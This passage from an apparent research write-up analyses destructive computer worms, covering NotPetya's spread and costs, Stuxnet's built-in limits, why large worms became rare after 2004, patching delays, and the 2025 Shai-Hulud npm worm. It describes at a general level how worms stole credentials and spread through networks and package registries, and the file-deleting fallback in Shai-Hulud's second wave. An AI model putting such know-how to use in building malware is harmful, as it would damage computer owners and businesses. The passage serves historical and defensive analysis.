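Microsoft's patch for that flaw was 15 weeks old by then, and WannaCry had given everyone a strong reason to install it, but stolen passwords made patching much less useful. Suppose a company has patched 990 of its 1,000 computers. With the exploit alone, a worm can infect only the remaining ten. But if an administrator has recently logged in to one of those ten, the worm can take the password from memory and use it to enter the patched 990. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that many firms put off updates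 for fear of disrupting their other software.

NotPetya put a company at risk mainly if one of the company's computers ran M.E.Doc or if its network was connected to another network with a computer that did. Because NotPetya did not search the internet for victims as WannaCry did, the number of machines it could reach, N in the growth equation, was much smaller. Inside the networks it reached, however, it often infected nearly everything. Halstead and Righetti cite a Ukrainian bank that lost 90% of its computers and the Ukrainian post office, which lost 70% although its staff tried to shut the systems down.

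NotPetya's payload encrypted the whole disk, so the computer could not start, whereas WannaCry had left the operating system alone. NotPetya then displayed a ransom demand as a disguise. Crosignani and colleagues note that the attackers had not designed the worm to keep track of the decryption keys, so paying could not restore the files.

### How many machines it infected

Halstead and Righetti put the total number of NotPetya infections at about 670,000, but the evidence for this is weak. They start from Maschmeyer's figure of 500,000 infections in Ukraine, which comes from one anonymous expert at a security company there. The expert based it on what he had seen while helping several large businesses recover. Halstead and Righetti then divide this figure by 0.75, because the security company ESET had reported that 75% of infections were in Ukraine.

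Other figures fit this estimate badly. A Ukrainian official said that NotPetya had wiped 10% of the country's computers, half of them beyond recovery. If that 10% was 500,000 machines, Ukraine had only five million computers, which seems low for a country of more than 40 million people. The foreign share of about 170,000 machines across some 64 countries also looks small, since the shipping company Maersk alone reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. Maersk may have reinstalled some machines that the worm had not reached, but the true total could easily be higher than 670,000.

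### What it cost

Halstead and Righetti found only one estimate of NotPetya's damage with a published method. For that estimate, Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles, and identified eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that the worm had hit directly. These companies lost $1.8 billion in total, including $670 million at the drug company Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at Maersk.

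They then used a database of business relationships to find these companies' customers, and compared the customers' results with those of similar firms whose suppliers had not been hit. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost another $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant losses among the eight companies' own suppliers or among the customers' customers. Halstead and Righetti describe the $7.3 billion as lost revenue, but the paper treats it as lost profit. Lost profit is closer to a real economic loss, because a firm that sells less usually also spends less.

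The total of $9.1 billion could be too high, because rivals may have gained some of the lost business and some sales were only delayed. The skincare company Beiersdorf said €35 million of its sales had moved from one quarter to the next, which may account for nearly all of the $43 million listed as its loss. The total could also be too low, because it leaves out Ukrainian and Russian companies, government agencies, hospitals and every privately held company.

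Halstead and Righetti converted the $9.1 billion to $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. Adding a rough allowance for Ukraine would raise the total to $17 billion. Their second method started from the Ukrainian finance minister's statement that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP. That is about $560 million, or about $1,100 per infected machine, and scaling it up for richer countries gave only $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time, and Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the first method. They settled on around $10 billion.

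The Irregular Warfare Initiative also puts the harm in Ukraine at no more than $560 million. If that is about right, roughly 95% of the measured cost fell on other countries, although they had only a quarter of the infections. Dollar figures understate what Ukrainians suffered, since losing the same amount of money hurts poorer people more. But even if the Ukrainian figure were ten times too low, more than half of the cost would still have fallen abroad.

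### Maersk's surviving server

NotPetya entered Maersk's network through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation that had M.E.Doc installed. It stopped the company's operations and caused chaos at ports around the world.

Large companies manage access to their networks with domain controllers, servers that hold records of every user and what each may do. They usually run several in different places, each with a copy of the same records. This protects the records if one server breaks down or burns, but a worm that can reach all the copies can wipe them all. Halstead and Righetti, citing the journalist Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm*, report that one of Maersk's backup domain controllers, in Ghana, survived because of a power cut there shortly before NotPetya struck.

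Because of that copy, Maersk did not have to rebuild its records from scratch. It reinstalled its machines in ten days and meanwhile handled about 80% of its usual volume by hand. Nobody had planned this, but a company can get the same protection by deliberately keeping one copy disconnected.

The blackout mattered a great deal to Maersk but probably much less to the worldwide total. If losing the last server had tripled Maersk's own costs, the measured damage would have risen by $600 million, or about 7%. If its customers had also lost four dollars for each additional dollar Maersk lost, which was the average ratio, the damage would have risen by about a third.

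### How much the narrow design saved

Halstead and Righetti argue that the attackers could have made NotPetya far worse with a simple change: letting it use EternalBlue to spread between networks, as WannaCry had, instead of only within them. They estimate the possible damage in two ways. If the whole world had lost 0.5% of its GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did, the total would have been $408 billion. If 5% of the world's two billion computers had needed replacing at $500 each, the total would have been $50 billion before counting lost business, although Halstead and Righetti give the result as $25 billion. NotPetya actually did about $10 billion of damage. By these estimates, its narrow design reduced the damage by a factor of somewhere between 5 and 40.

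Both calculations assume that a global version would have hit every country as hard as Ukraine, which is doubtful. In Ukraine the attackers could enter companies across the country at once through software those companies trusted. Elsewhere the worm would have had to find unpatched machines that accepted connections from the internet, and WannaCry had probably prompted many owners to patch theirs. But from each machine it infected, the worm could have used stolen passwords to spread through a whole network, which WannaCry could not do. A global NotPetya would probably have done several times as much damage, though $408 billion is hard to believe.

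### Whether Sandworm expected the damage abroad

The attackers behind NotPetya chose an entry point that made Ukrainian victims more likely, but the worm could still spread to a multinational's headquarters from any Ukrainian office that used M.E.Doc. The attackers had some warning of this, because the earlier XData attack had reached other countries by the same route on a small scale. An early count cited by Maschmeyer put 91% of XData's victims in Ukraine and some in Russia.

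Some commentators think the attackers caused the foreign damage deliberately, to warn companies that doing business in Ukraine was dangerous. Maschmeyer finds little evidence for this, and points out that other observers have read different messages into the attack. The worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company, which is hard to explain if the attack was a warning to foreigners. ESET's researchers concluded that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities". Sandworm most likely foresaw some infections abroad and accepted them, but badly misjudged how many there would be.

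### Stuxnet's built-in limits

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its payload activated only when it found Siemens control systems of the kind used there. On an ordinary office computer, the worm copied itself and damaged nothing. Researchers who took the code apart also found that an infected USB drive would pass the worm to at most three computers, and that the worm would stop spreading on June 24, 2012.

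Neither the cap on new infections nor the end date kept Stuxnet inside the plant. Even if each infected machine infects only three others, a single infection leads to more than 59,000 in the tenth round. The cap also did not apply to copies that spread over local networks. The end date was too late to keep the operation secret, because VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, found the worm on June 17, 2010. An earlier date would have reduced the risk of discovery but given the worm less time to reach Natanz.

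Stuxnet's check for Siemens equipment was much better at limiting damage. One dataset puts Stuxnet's damage at $2.9 billion, but Halstead and Righetti could not trace the figure's source and doubt that the true cost reached even $800 million. Such precision required extensive intelligence about the plant, as well as malware and exploits estimated to have cost between $3 million and $20 million in 2005 dollars.

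A limit on spread works only if the author correctly predicts how the worm will travel, while a check in the payload works wherever a copy ends up. NotPetya had no comparable check for Ukrainian machines, although a crude one would have been easy to add. Conficker A had shut itself down on computers with a Ukrainian keyboard setting. If NotPetya had done the reverse and encrypted only computers with that setting, it would probably have spared nearly all of Maersk's. It would also have missed Ukrainians who used a Russian keyboard, and the obvious target would have spoiled its disguise as ordinary ransomware.

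### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer's general explanation for why states lose control of such operations is that hackers work in secret inside systems other people built, which forces them to trade off speed, intensity and control. He calls this the subversive trilemma. Speed is how soon an operation has an effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the attackers' hold on the system they have entered and the effects they produce through it.

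Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximize at most two of three things: speed, intensity of effects, and control. Attackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes and are easier to discover. Hitting more machines makes it more likely that a victim will notice. Tight control takes longer and usually means fewer or less sensitive targets.

The table compares Stuxnet with three of Sandworm's operations, using Maschmeyer's development times.

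| Operation | Development time | Reach | Harm to each target | Failure of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 5 years | Far beyond Natanz | Damage to centrifuges, almost none elsewhere | Spread and discovery |
| Kyiv power grid, 2016 | 31 months | One substation | Power cut of 75 minutes | Attempt at lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 670,000 machines | Permanent loss of data | Spread and harm abroad |
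| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Reversible encryption | Little, by Maschmeyer's account |

NotPetya fits the theory well, because Sandworm developed it quickly, it did enormous harm, and Sandworm lost control of it. BadRabbit, which Sandworm released four months later, is the most useful comparison because it used largely the same code. The group made BadRabbit's encryption reversible, and Maschmeyer says that it relied on people to install a fake software update instead of letting the program spread by itself. As a result, Sandworm had more control and BadRabbit did much less damage.

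The comparison between NotPetya and BadRabbit has two weaknesses. About 65% of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, so Sandworm controlled the number of victims much better than their location. Maschmeyer also dates the start of work on BadRabbit to September 2016, three months before work on NotPetya began. The group was apparently developing both at once, so the difference between 6 and 12 months of development is weak evidence of how much effort each one took.

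The power grid attack shows how hard the trilemma is to refute. Sandworm spent 31 months on it but entered network addresses in the wrong order, and the part meant to cause lasting damage failed. The operation was slow, had little effect and was poorly controlled. Maschmeyer counts it as support because the hackers attempted something more intense than before. But if an operation that does badly on all three measures still confirms the trilemma, only one that does well on all three could count against it.

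Stuxnet's developers gave up speed, which should have allowed them both intensity and control. They controlled the worm's effects but not its spread. Treating these two kinds of control as one hides the main difference between Stuxnet and NotPetya.

The published debate is mostly about whether cyber operations help states achieve their goals. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that judging these operations to be of limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that any operation that depends on secret exploitation faces the trade-off. A Lawfare review of his later book states the claim more cautiously: attackers can often achieve only two of the three.

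Even if Maschmeyer is right about usefulness, the trilemma does not limit how much damage a worm can do. It describes what happens when everything else stays the same, so a more skilled team could improve on all three measures at once. It also restrains only attackers who want control. NotPetya's spread was a failure for Russia because it had consequences Russia did not want, but the same spread would have done very little harm to the aims of an attacker who wanted to wreck as many computers as possible.

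### Fear of blowback

States have reason to worry that a worm will hurt them or their allies, either directly or through other governments' reactions. NotPetya damaged the Russian oil company Rosneft and led the United States, Britain and Australia to condemn Russia publicly. The United States also imposed sanctions in March 2018 and charged six GRU officers in 2020.

Halstead and Righetti report that Russia has not used a worm since NotPetya, and they know of no other state that has released a destructive one. They suggest that states may fear the backlash. States may also lack suitable exploits, or prefer to save the ones they have for espionage, which other governments largely tolerate. They add that few states want indiscriminate destruction outside a war, and that conventional weapons often work better during one.

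Sandworm released the much narrower BadRabbit in October 2017, months before the public condemnation and the sanctions. This timing suggests that something other than official punishment first made the group more careful. Seeing NotPetya get out of control and hit Russian companies may have been enough to do so.

Very damaging state attacks were also rare before NotPetya. The Irregular Warfare Initiative counts 24 major cyber catastrophes since 1998. Of those with losses of at least $800 million, it attributes only three to states: NotPetya, WannaCry and the Yaha email worm. Halstead and Righetti, though, classify Yaha's creators as a non-state group. So whatever discouraged states from releasing such worms was already doing so before they saw what could go wrong with Russia's NotPetya.

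This fear does not restrain every state equally. North Korea has less to lose because it has few systems connected to the internet and is already under heavy sanctions, although a worm could still hit China, its main trading partner. Russia released NotPetya during a conflict with Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti asked four security experts and 13 successful forecasters how likely at least one of the most capable states was to be willing to launch a data-damaging worm within a year. The median answer was 35% among the experts and 5% among the forecasters. Halstead and Righetti themselves estimated 3%.

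## Why large worms became rare after 2004

The outbreaks described so far all got past the defenses of their time. If attackers released a hundred worms, and patches and firewalls stopped 95 of them after a few dozen infections each, those 95 would never become famous, and anyone who studied the other five would find that defense failed every time. Counting large worms over the years better shows what defense prevented, because successful defense should make the count fall. The count fell sharply after 2004, but this may also be because attackers lost interest in worms.

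### Counting the large worms

Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, compiled a list of costly cyber incidents that Halstead and Righetti consider the best available data on past worms. An incident qualifies if it hit a significant number of companies and a public source put the damage at $800 million or more, adjusted for inflation. More than 25 companies definitely counts as a significant number, and more than ten plausibly does. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) explains that he chose a threshold of $800 million instead of $1 billion because the lower figure added two incidents to a short list.

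An earlier version of the list had 21 incidents, and Halstead and Righetti count 17 of them as worms. Thirteen of the worms date from 1999 to 2004 and only four from the next 19 years.

| Period | Spread by email only | By email and by attacking machines directly | By direct attack only | Worms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 2005–2023 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.2 |

The four later worms are Storm Worm (2007), Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya. Johansmeyer's 2026 version runs to 2025 and adds no worms. Email worms almost disappeared, while worms that attack machines directly became about a quarter as common. The estimate for direct attacks is rough because it compares four worms with three.

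The damage figures behind the list are poor, as Johansmeyer admits. Many come from popular articles about the worst viruses ever. For SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, he chose figures close to those of mi2g, a security firm that did not explain its method and that critics accused of spreading fear. Halstead and Righetti think the SoBig and MyDoom figures are far too high. Melissa is on the list at $1.3 billion, although the FBI put its damage at $80 million, too little to qualify. Sasser qualifies only because adjusting for inflation nearly doubles its $500 million figure.

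Exaggerated estimates would create a false decline only if exaggeration had become less common over time, and Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think it had. However, fewer firms may have published such figures after mi2g made its estimates about twenty years ago, which would have made a later worm of the same size less likely to appear on the list. But the list also leaves out Blaster, a major worm of 2003, and adding it would make the decline steeper.

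Antivirus companies also noticed the decline at the time. In early 2005, iTnews' *Net viruses plummet but Zafi and Netsky hold fast* reported that they were seeing less malware than at any time in the previous year. The decline was therefore real, even if the list can't show that it was exactly tenfold.

### Windows XP's new defaults

In June 2004, four NSA analysts published *The Case for Using Layered Defenses to Stop Worms* (Albanese, Wiacek and colleagues, 2004), a study of about 30 recent worms. They found that most of the worms needed a user to run them and that few used flaws unknown to the public. Commonly available defenses could have dealt with everything these worms did, but administrators often hadn't installed them.

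Microsoft addressed part of this problem by changing what Windows did when its owner did nothing. In 2003, Windows XP did not turn on a firewall by default, and most people had to download patches themselves, as Mikko Hypponen (2013) of the security company F-Secure recalled in *One Decade Ago*. Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004, turned on both the firewall and automatic patching unless the owner chose otherwise. Microsoft saw the share of XP machines with current patches rise from 5% to 90%, according to Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues (2020), in *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?*

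If those figures are right, the unpatched share fell from 95% to 10%. A worm using a flaw that Microsoft had already patched would have 9.5 times fewer XP machines to infect and, by the growth equation, would take 9.5 times as long to double. For a worm as fast as Code Red, the doubling time would rise from 23 minutes to more than three and a half hours. But the 90% figure is too optimistic for a recent patch, since about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch against Conficker almost three months after Microsoft released it.

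In October 2003, Microsoft had also begun releasing patches on a fixed day each month, which made them easier for administrators to plan for. But the schedule also helped attackers, who learned to study each month's patches to find the flaws and then attack machines whose owners had not yet installed the updates.

A firewall can stop even a worm whose exploit nobody has seen before, because it blocks connections that the computer did not request. Many home routers do much the same as a side effect of letting several computers share one internet address. When a computer opens a web page, the router records which machine requested it and passes the reply on. A worm's message from outside is not a reply to any request, so the router has no machine to send it to and drops it.

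In August 2006, *The End of the Worm Era* (Seltzer, 2006) credited these two changes with ending large network worms. Microsoft had just patched a flaw like those Blaster and Sasser had used. Attackers had working exploits within a day or two and soon released a worm, Wargbot, but it never became significant. Seltzer thought anyone still vulnerable to it probably had plenty of other malware already.

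He also cited figures from Microsoft's malware removal tool for March 2006, when machines with Service Pack 2 accounted for 3% of removals and machines running older versions of XP for 63%. If the two groups had been equally large, a machine with the update would have been 21 times less likely to need cleaning. However, people who installed the update may have been more careful in other ways, and the tool removed many kinds of malware besides worms.

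A group of worms from August 2005 shows the effect of this protection more directly. Help Net Security's *Major Botwar Increases in Scale and Force* reported that the worms could infect only Windows 2000 machines without a firewall. The attackers had a working exploit and were trying to spread their worms, but few machines were open to infection.

### Mail filtering

Firewalls and routers do little against a worm that arrives as an email attachment, and nine of the 13 early worms spread only that way. Microsoft introduced an email filter called SmartScreen in 2003, and by 2004 it blocked more than 90% of unwanted mail. Google now claims its filters catch more than 99.9%.

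A filter that catches 90% of a worm's messages can prevent far more than 90% of its infections. Suppose each infected computer would infect five others before its owner cleaned it without the filter. With the filter, it infects an average of 0.5, so each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

The effect on worms is less certain, because the companies' figures are for spam in general. A filter may miss a new worm until someone identifies it, and in 2004 many people used mail systems without a good filter. But filtering is a better explanation for the end of email worms than criminals losing interest in email. They have kept sending spam and malicious attachments, and would presumably have used worms to do it if worms had still worked well.

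In Securelist's *The end of the Age of Worms?*, apparently from October 2004, an antivirus analyst wondered why no serious email worm had appeared for months. He credited better detection but also mentioned the arrests of virus writers around the world. As with Conficker, fear of prosecution may have changed what some attackers were willing to do.

### Whether worms became harder to write

Halstead and Righetti also cite a study of how much work malware takes. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 malicious programs written between 1975 and 2016. They estimated the effort behind each one with a standard formula from software engineering:

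effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

By this measure, most programs from the 1990s took about one person-month. Halstead and Righetti say the average rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018. But Calleja and colleagues report 10 to 20 person-months as early as the mid-2000s. The estimates are two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, two person-months for Sasser and eight person-months for MyDoom.

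This is weak evidence that better defense made worms harder to write. Only 58 of the 456 programs were worms. The formula measures only the length of the code, and the longest programs were mostly tools for running botnets and controlling other people's computers. These tools need databases and web pages for their operators, so they could have grown because attackers wanted more features. Calleja and colleagues also found a lot of copied code, which takes less work to produce than the formula assumes.

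*Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) applied the same formula to another collection of malware and found very different results, with a median of 0.4 person-months and a maximum of about 2.5.

Code length is an especially poor guide to the effort of writing a worm, because the hard part can be short. Slammer was 376 bytes long, so it had at most 376 instructions, and the formula would give it less than one person-month. The difficulty of building an exploit is more relevant. EternalBlue gave an attacker full control of a machine by itself, whereas Halstead and Righetti report that the same result today would probably take a chain of three or four exploits. One exploit broker's highest offer also rose from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Part of that increase may reflect break-ins now being worth more, but the need for longer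 chains suggests that defense has made powerful exploits harder to develop.

### From fame to profit

In Naraine (2005), *Sasser*, a Microsoft manager attributed a year without a major network worm partly to the default firewall and to the 200 million customers who now received patches automatically. Marc Maiffret of eEye, the company that had found the flaws behind Code Red and Witty, disagreed. He said there had been no big attack only because nobody had decided to write one. Worms frightened people into patching, which hurt attackers who wanted to keep using the same flaws quietly.

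Maiffret also thought that one year was too short to prove anything, since there had been only about five major worms in the previous five years. He was right, because if such worms appear at random about once a year, 37% of years will have none. But the next large network worm after Sasser, Conficker, came four and a half years later, and the chance of so long a gap at the old rate is only about 1%.

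An attacker who wants money might avoid a worm even if he could build one, because a conspicuous outbreak attracts researchers and police, as Conficker did. Extorting a few large companies also lets him study each one and demand what it can pay, while a worm leaves him negotiating with thousands of small victims. WannaCry's bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, or roughly a dollar for each infected machine, partly because of errors in its payment system. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a single targeted attack.

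But attackers seeking profit did not give up worms right away. Halstead and Righetti think SoBig may have been a moneymaking scheme in 2003. F-Secure's Hypponen thought the August 2005 worms came from three gangs competing to build the largest network of infected machines, and some versions removed a rival's worm. Criminals later used Storm Worm and Conficker to build botnets. Profit-seeking attackers had reason to prefer quieter worms and smaller attacks, but that alone does not explain why large worms became so rare.

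If defense made large worms rare, attackers should have kept releasing worms that soon died out, whereas a loss of interest should have led to few attempts. In a March 2005 story on the security site HITB, Hypponen said that virus writers had not tried to spread network worms in recent months. He suspected that this was partly because such worms are harder to write than other malware. This suggests that attackers lacked interest or skill at the start of the decline, but the failed or limited worms of August 2005 and 2006 point to defense.

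The timing also suggests more than one cause. The gap in network worms began after Sasser in May 2004, three months before Microsoft released Service Pack 2, and most XP machines didn't receive the update until much later. Its new defaults can't have caused the first months of the decline, though they may well explain why it lasted.

These causes reinforced each other. Attackers couldn't use a worm to make money from a machine that a firewall protected from it, so defense made worms less profitable as well as less likely to spread. Some attackers who seemed to have lost interest in worms may have done so because the defenses worked.

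### What happened after the 2017 leak

The publication of EternalBlue in April 2017 gave every attacker a powerful exploit, and the first large worms in more than eight years appeared within 11 weeks. The leak should have made little difference if attackers had avoided worms only because they preferred other crimes. Halstead and Righetti call this a natural experiment and conclude that the shortage of such exploits had been the main obstacle to large worms.

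But North Korea and Russia released the two worms, whereas individual hackers had written most of the early ones. Halstead and Righetti infer that other attackers who wanted to cause that much damage could not build a worm in the month or two after the leak. The two states may simply have had a head start. Researchers had found an early version of WannaCry, without the code for spreading, in February 2017, and Russia's Sandworm group had been working on NotPetya since December 2016. Anyone who started from nothing in April had to finish before too many people installed a patch that was already a month old.

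At least one other person or group built a worm with the stolen NSA tools. EternalRocks appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of them, compared with WannaCry's two. It had no destructive payload. Its developer shut it down within weeks because of the press attention, which fits the view that publicity deters attackers. Nobody knows who the developer was or how skilled they were. If it was an individual hacker, then at least one person outside a government could write such a worm but did not want to do damage with it.

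A secret exploit soon becomes worthless once it is used in a worm, but a leaked one was going to lose its value anyway. The leak therefore shows that easy access to a strong exploit can bring worms back, but Halstead and Righetti can't tell whether the two states had lacked such an exploit before the leak or had been saving theirs for spying.

### BlueKeep

In May 2019, Microsoft disclosed BlueKeep, a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Experts judged that a worm could exploit it. According to *Enterprise Security Incident Analysis and Countermeasures Based on the T-Mobile Data Breach* (2025), the flaw affected older versions of Windows, from XP to Windows 7, and Microsoft and the NSA urged people to patch immediately. No worm large enough for Johansmeyer's list followed.

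The absence of a large worm in this case fits either explanation. The warnings may have persuaded enough people to patch, or attackers may have preferred to break into a few valuable machines unnoticed. But in the year after Sasser, Microsoft issued 32 critical bulletins about flaws that attackers could exploit without any action by the user, and none led to a large worm. Since most such flaws never do, the absence of one here is weak evidence for either explanation.

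Attackers received EternalBlue as a finished exploit that the NSA had used for at least five years, but BlueKeep was disclosed only as a flaw, so they had to build their own exploit. This difference supports Halstead and Righetti's view that reliable exploits are scarcer than serious flaws. Two cases can't establish this, and a record of what attackers tried to do with BlueKeep would be better evidence. Worms that died out would suggest that defense or poor exploits had stopped them, while quiet break-ins would suggest that attackers preferred to use the flaw for something other than a worm.

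### How fast people install patches

Automatic updates did not end slow patching, particularly in companies. Many firms still put off updates for fear of disruption, and in one survey that Jenkins and colleagues cite, administrators estimated that 8.6% of patches fail.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) cites data from almost 300 companies, which took a median of 100 days to fix a flaw and 392 days to fix three quarters of their flaws. Fixes can take even longer to reach software without automatic updates. *RPKI* (2024) examined programs that help internet networks check whether traffic routes are genuine. Administrators have to update these programs by hand, and 41.2% of installations had at least one serious flaw that had been publicly known for more than a year.

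*CVEs With a CVSS Score Greater Than or Equal to 9* (2026), a study of critical flaws from 2009 to 2024, also describes persistent delays in patching. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, had a patch within two days, but affected companies took more than six months on average to install it.

Attackers exploit flaws much faster than companies fix them. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites a study of 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers exploited before or after disclosure. The average time to exploit was five days, and 97 of the flaws were zero-days. If companies fix flaws at a steady rate and take a median of 100 days, about 97% of companies are still vulnerable on the fifth day.

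*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) combines attack and defense in a model that multiplies the share of unpatched machines by the share of flaws for which attackers have an exploit. The result peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. The model covers only the minority of flaws that became public before a patch existed. For those flaws, the slow installation of patches matters much more than the time taken to write them.

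Large worms are rare today even though attackers have exploits long before most companies have installed the patch, so quick patching is probably not the main reason for the decline. Firewalls make unpatched machines hard for a worm to reach from the internet, and most of the flaws that attackers exploit, unlike the one EternalBlue used, do not give them full control of millions of machines. Criminals with such an exploit can usually make more money by selling it or using it quietly. The patching that matters most against worms is probably automatic updating of ordinary Windows computers, which company surveys do not measure well.

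## Shai-Hulud: worms in software package registries, 2025–2026

Firewalls and a shortage of powerful exploits helped make large worms rare. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 avoided both obstacles by using publishers' stolen credentials to spread through npm, a registry of JavaScript code.

A package registry is a public library of code that programmers reuse instead of writing their own. A package might convert colors for a website and depend on several others, which the npm program downloads along with it. GitHub runs the npm registry and calls it the largest in the world, with over 30,000 packages published each day. Many programmers publish with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. They often keep it on their own computer or on a build server, a machine that assembles and tests software automatically.

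When somebody installed an infected package, a setup script searched the machine for tokens and other credentials. If it found an npm token, the worm published new versions of the 20 most popular packages that the token could change, with a copy of itself in each, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025). Anyone who then installed one of those versions could be infected. In Weaver and colleagues' classification, this is a passive worm, which waits for victims to contact it. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not help, because the victim's computer starts the download.

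For Shai-Hulud, β in the growth equation depends on how often people install infected packages and how many of their machines hold a publishing token. Someone who installs packages but doesn't publish any can lose credentials without spreading the worm.

### The first wave

Eriksen dated the first altered package to about 17:58 UTC on September 14. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that the company received its first warning the same day. Kurmi (2025), in *ctrl/tinycolor and 40+ NPM Packages Compromised*, credits the discovery to a user who raised the alarm publicly. On September 16, Eriksen was still seeing occasional infected versions, but no new packages had been infected for about six hours. GitHub deleted the infected copies and blocked uploads that matched the worm, but did not say how long this took.

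CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 compromised packages in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), and GitHub said it had removed more than 500. Krebs on Security had counted at least 187. Briefly's news summary *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* mentions 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so the larger figure may count versions rather than packages. None of these sources gives the number of developers' accounts the worm used.

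The attackers wanted credentials, including those for cloud services. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said in Decipher (2025) that people took this attack more seriously than the usual attempts to steal cryptocurrency. The cloud security company Wiz found that several of the first infected packages belonged to known victims of an August theft that targeted users of the programming tool Nx. The attackers probably used credentials stolen in that theft to start this attack.

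The attackers made the worm easier to find by having it post stolen credentials in a public folder, or repository, named "Shai-Hulud" on the victim's own GitHub account. Researchers could search for the repository, and other criminals could read its contents. The worm also sent the credentials to a single web address, which apparently stopped working because it received too much traffic. Neither problem stopped the worm from publishing more copies of itself.

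GitHub thought the worm could have led to "an endless stream of attacks" if the company and volunteer programmers had not acted in time. CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) reports that GitHub said in October it had resolved the incident and added controls to prevent another. The second wave came a month later.

### The second wave

Eriksen's *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* dates the first infected packages to 03:16 UTC on November 24. The new version could infect up to 100 packages at a time instead of 20, and it ran before installation instead of after. The table combines Eriksen's detection times with the removal times that Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* collected from three of the affected publishers.

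| Publisher | First infected package (UTC) | Removal (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncAPI | 03:16 | 11:46 | 8½ hours |
| PostHog | 04:11 | By 09:30 | Up to 5⅓ hours |
| Postman | 05:09 | 11:30 | 6⅓ hours |

Eriksen listed 492 infected packages, while Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counted 796. Wiz collected more than 30,000 repositories of stolen data, with tokens from over 500 GitHub accounts. Unit 42 (2025), the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had earlier found 25,000 repositories across about 350 accounts. Repositories can outnumber infected machines, because a build server could run the same job repeatedly and post the same data each time. About half of the system descriptions that Wiz recovered were unique. Only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines.

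Download figures overstate the size of such outbreaks. The packages on Eriksen's list had 132 million downloads a month, or about 1.1 million in six hours. If all of those downloads had delivered a working worm, there should have been far more than 30,000 repositories. Many projects specify an older version of a package, and some of the infected versions did not work.

Eriksen found that many infected packages contained the program meant to start the worm but not the worm itself, a mistake he thought had limited the attack. A second bug protected some of the most valuable credentials. The worm tried to collect secrets from three cloud providers in one step, and Wiz thinks a failure with any of them made the whole step fail. The file meant for the results was always empty, although the worm still found some cloud credentials elsewhere on victims' machines.

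There is little evidence about who was responsible. Wiz told The Hacker News (2025) that the second wave might involve different people from the first. Aikido tried to infer a motive from a username, which its researchers thought suggested an outsider challenging a complacent system. The worm again mainly stole credentials, and this behavior is better evidence of motive.

### The destructive fallback

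The second version also contained code to destroy files. If it could neither find usable credentials nor post what it had stolen, it tried to overwrite and delete every writable file in the user's home directory, which normally holds their documents and projects. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) noted that the original worm had no such code.

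Witty had to damage disks gradually so that infected machines could keep spreading it. Shai-Hulud's fallback destroyed files without slowing the worm's spread, because it ran only on machines that the worm could not use to steal credentials or spread. The fallback probably ran rarely, since a copy that found no GitHub token could use one that the worm had posted from an earlier victim. Removing those posts may therefore have made file deletion more likely on machines infected later.

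Red Canary, another security company, said the effect of the deletion was hard to predict and considered the exposed credentials the main risk. Most infections were on build servers, many of them temporary systems whose files would soon disappear anyway. Wiz's figures cover leaked secrets, not deleted files, so it is unclear whether the second wave damaged data on enough machines to count as a data-damaging worm.

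### What one operator can undo

Code Red's victims each had to clean and patch their own machines, and a month later many had not. GitHub, which runs npm, could delete an infected package version so that nobody could download it from npm again. It could also cancel stolen npm tokens to stop the worm from publishing with them. GitHub also ran the site where the worm posted the data it stole.

Blocking infected packages is a powerful defense when a few of them cause most of the infections. Wiz found that two packages accounted for over 60% of infections in the second wave. If GitHub had blocked those two at the start, infections would have fallen by a factor of at least 2.5, and by more if the two had also indirectly infected some of the remaining victims.

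Wiz credits removals by npm and the publishers for a sharp drop in new repositories on November 24. Within a week, new repositories had fallen to tens a day. But on December 1 more than 200 appeared in just over 12 hours, so some copies were still spreading or running.

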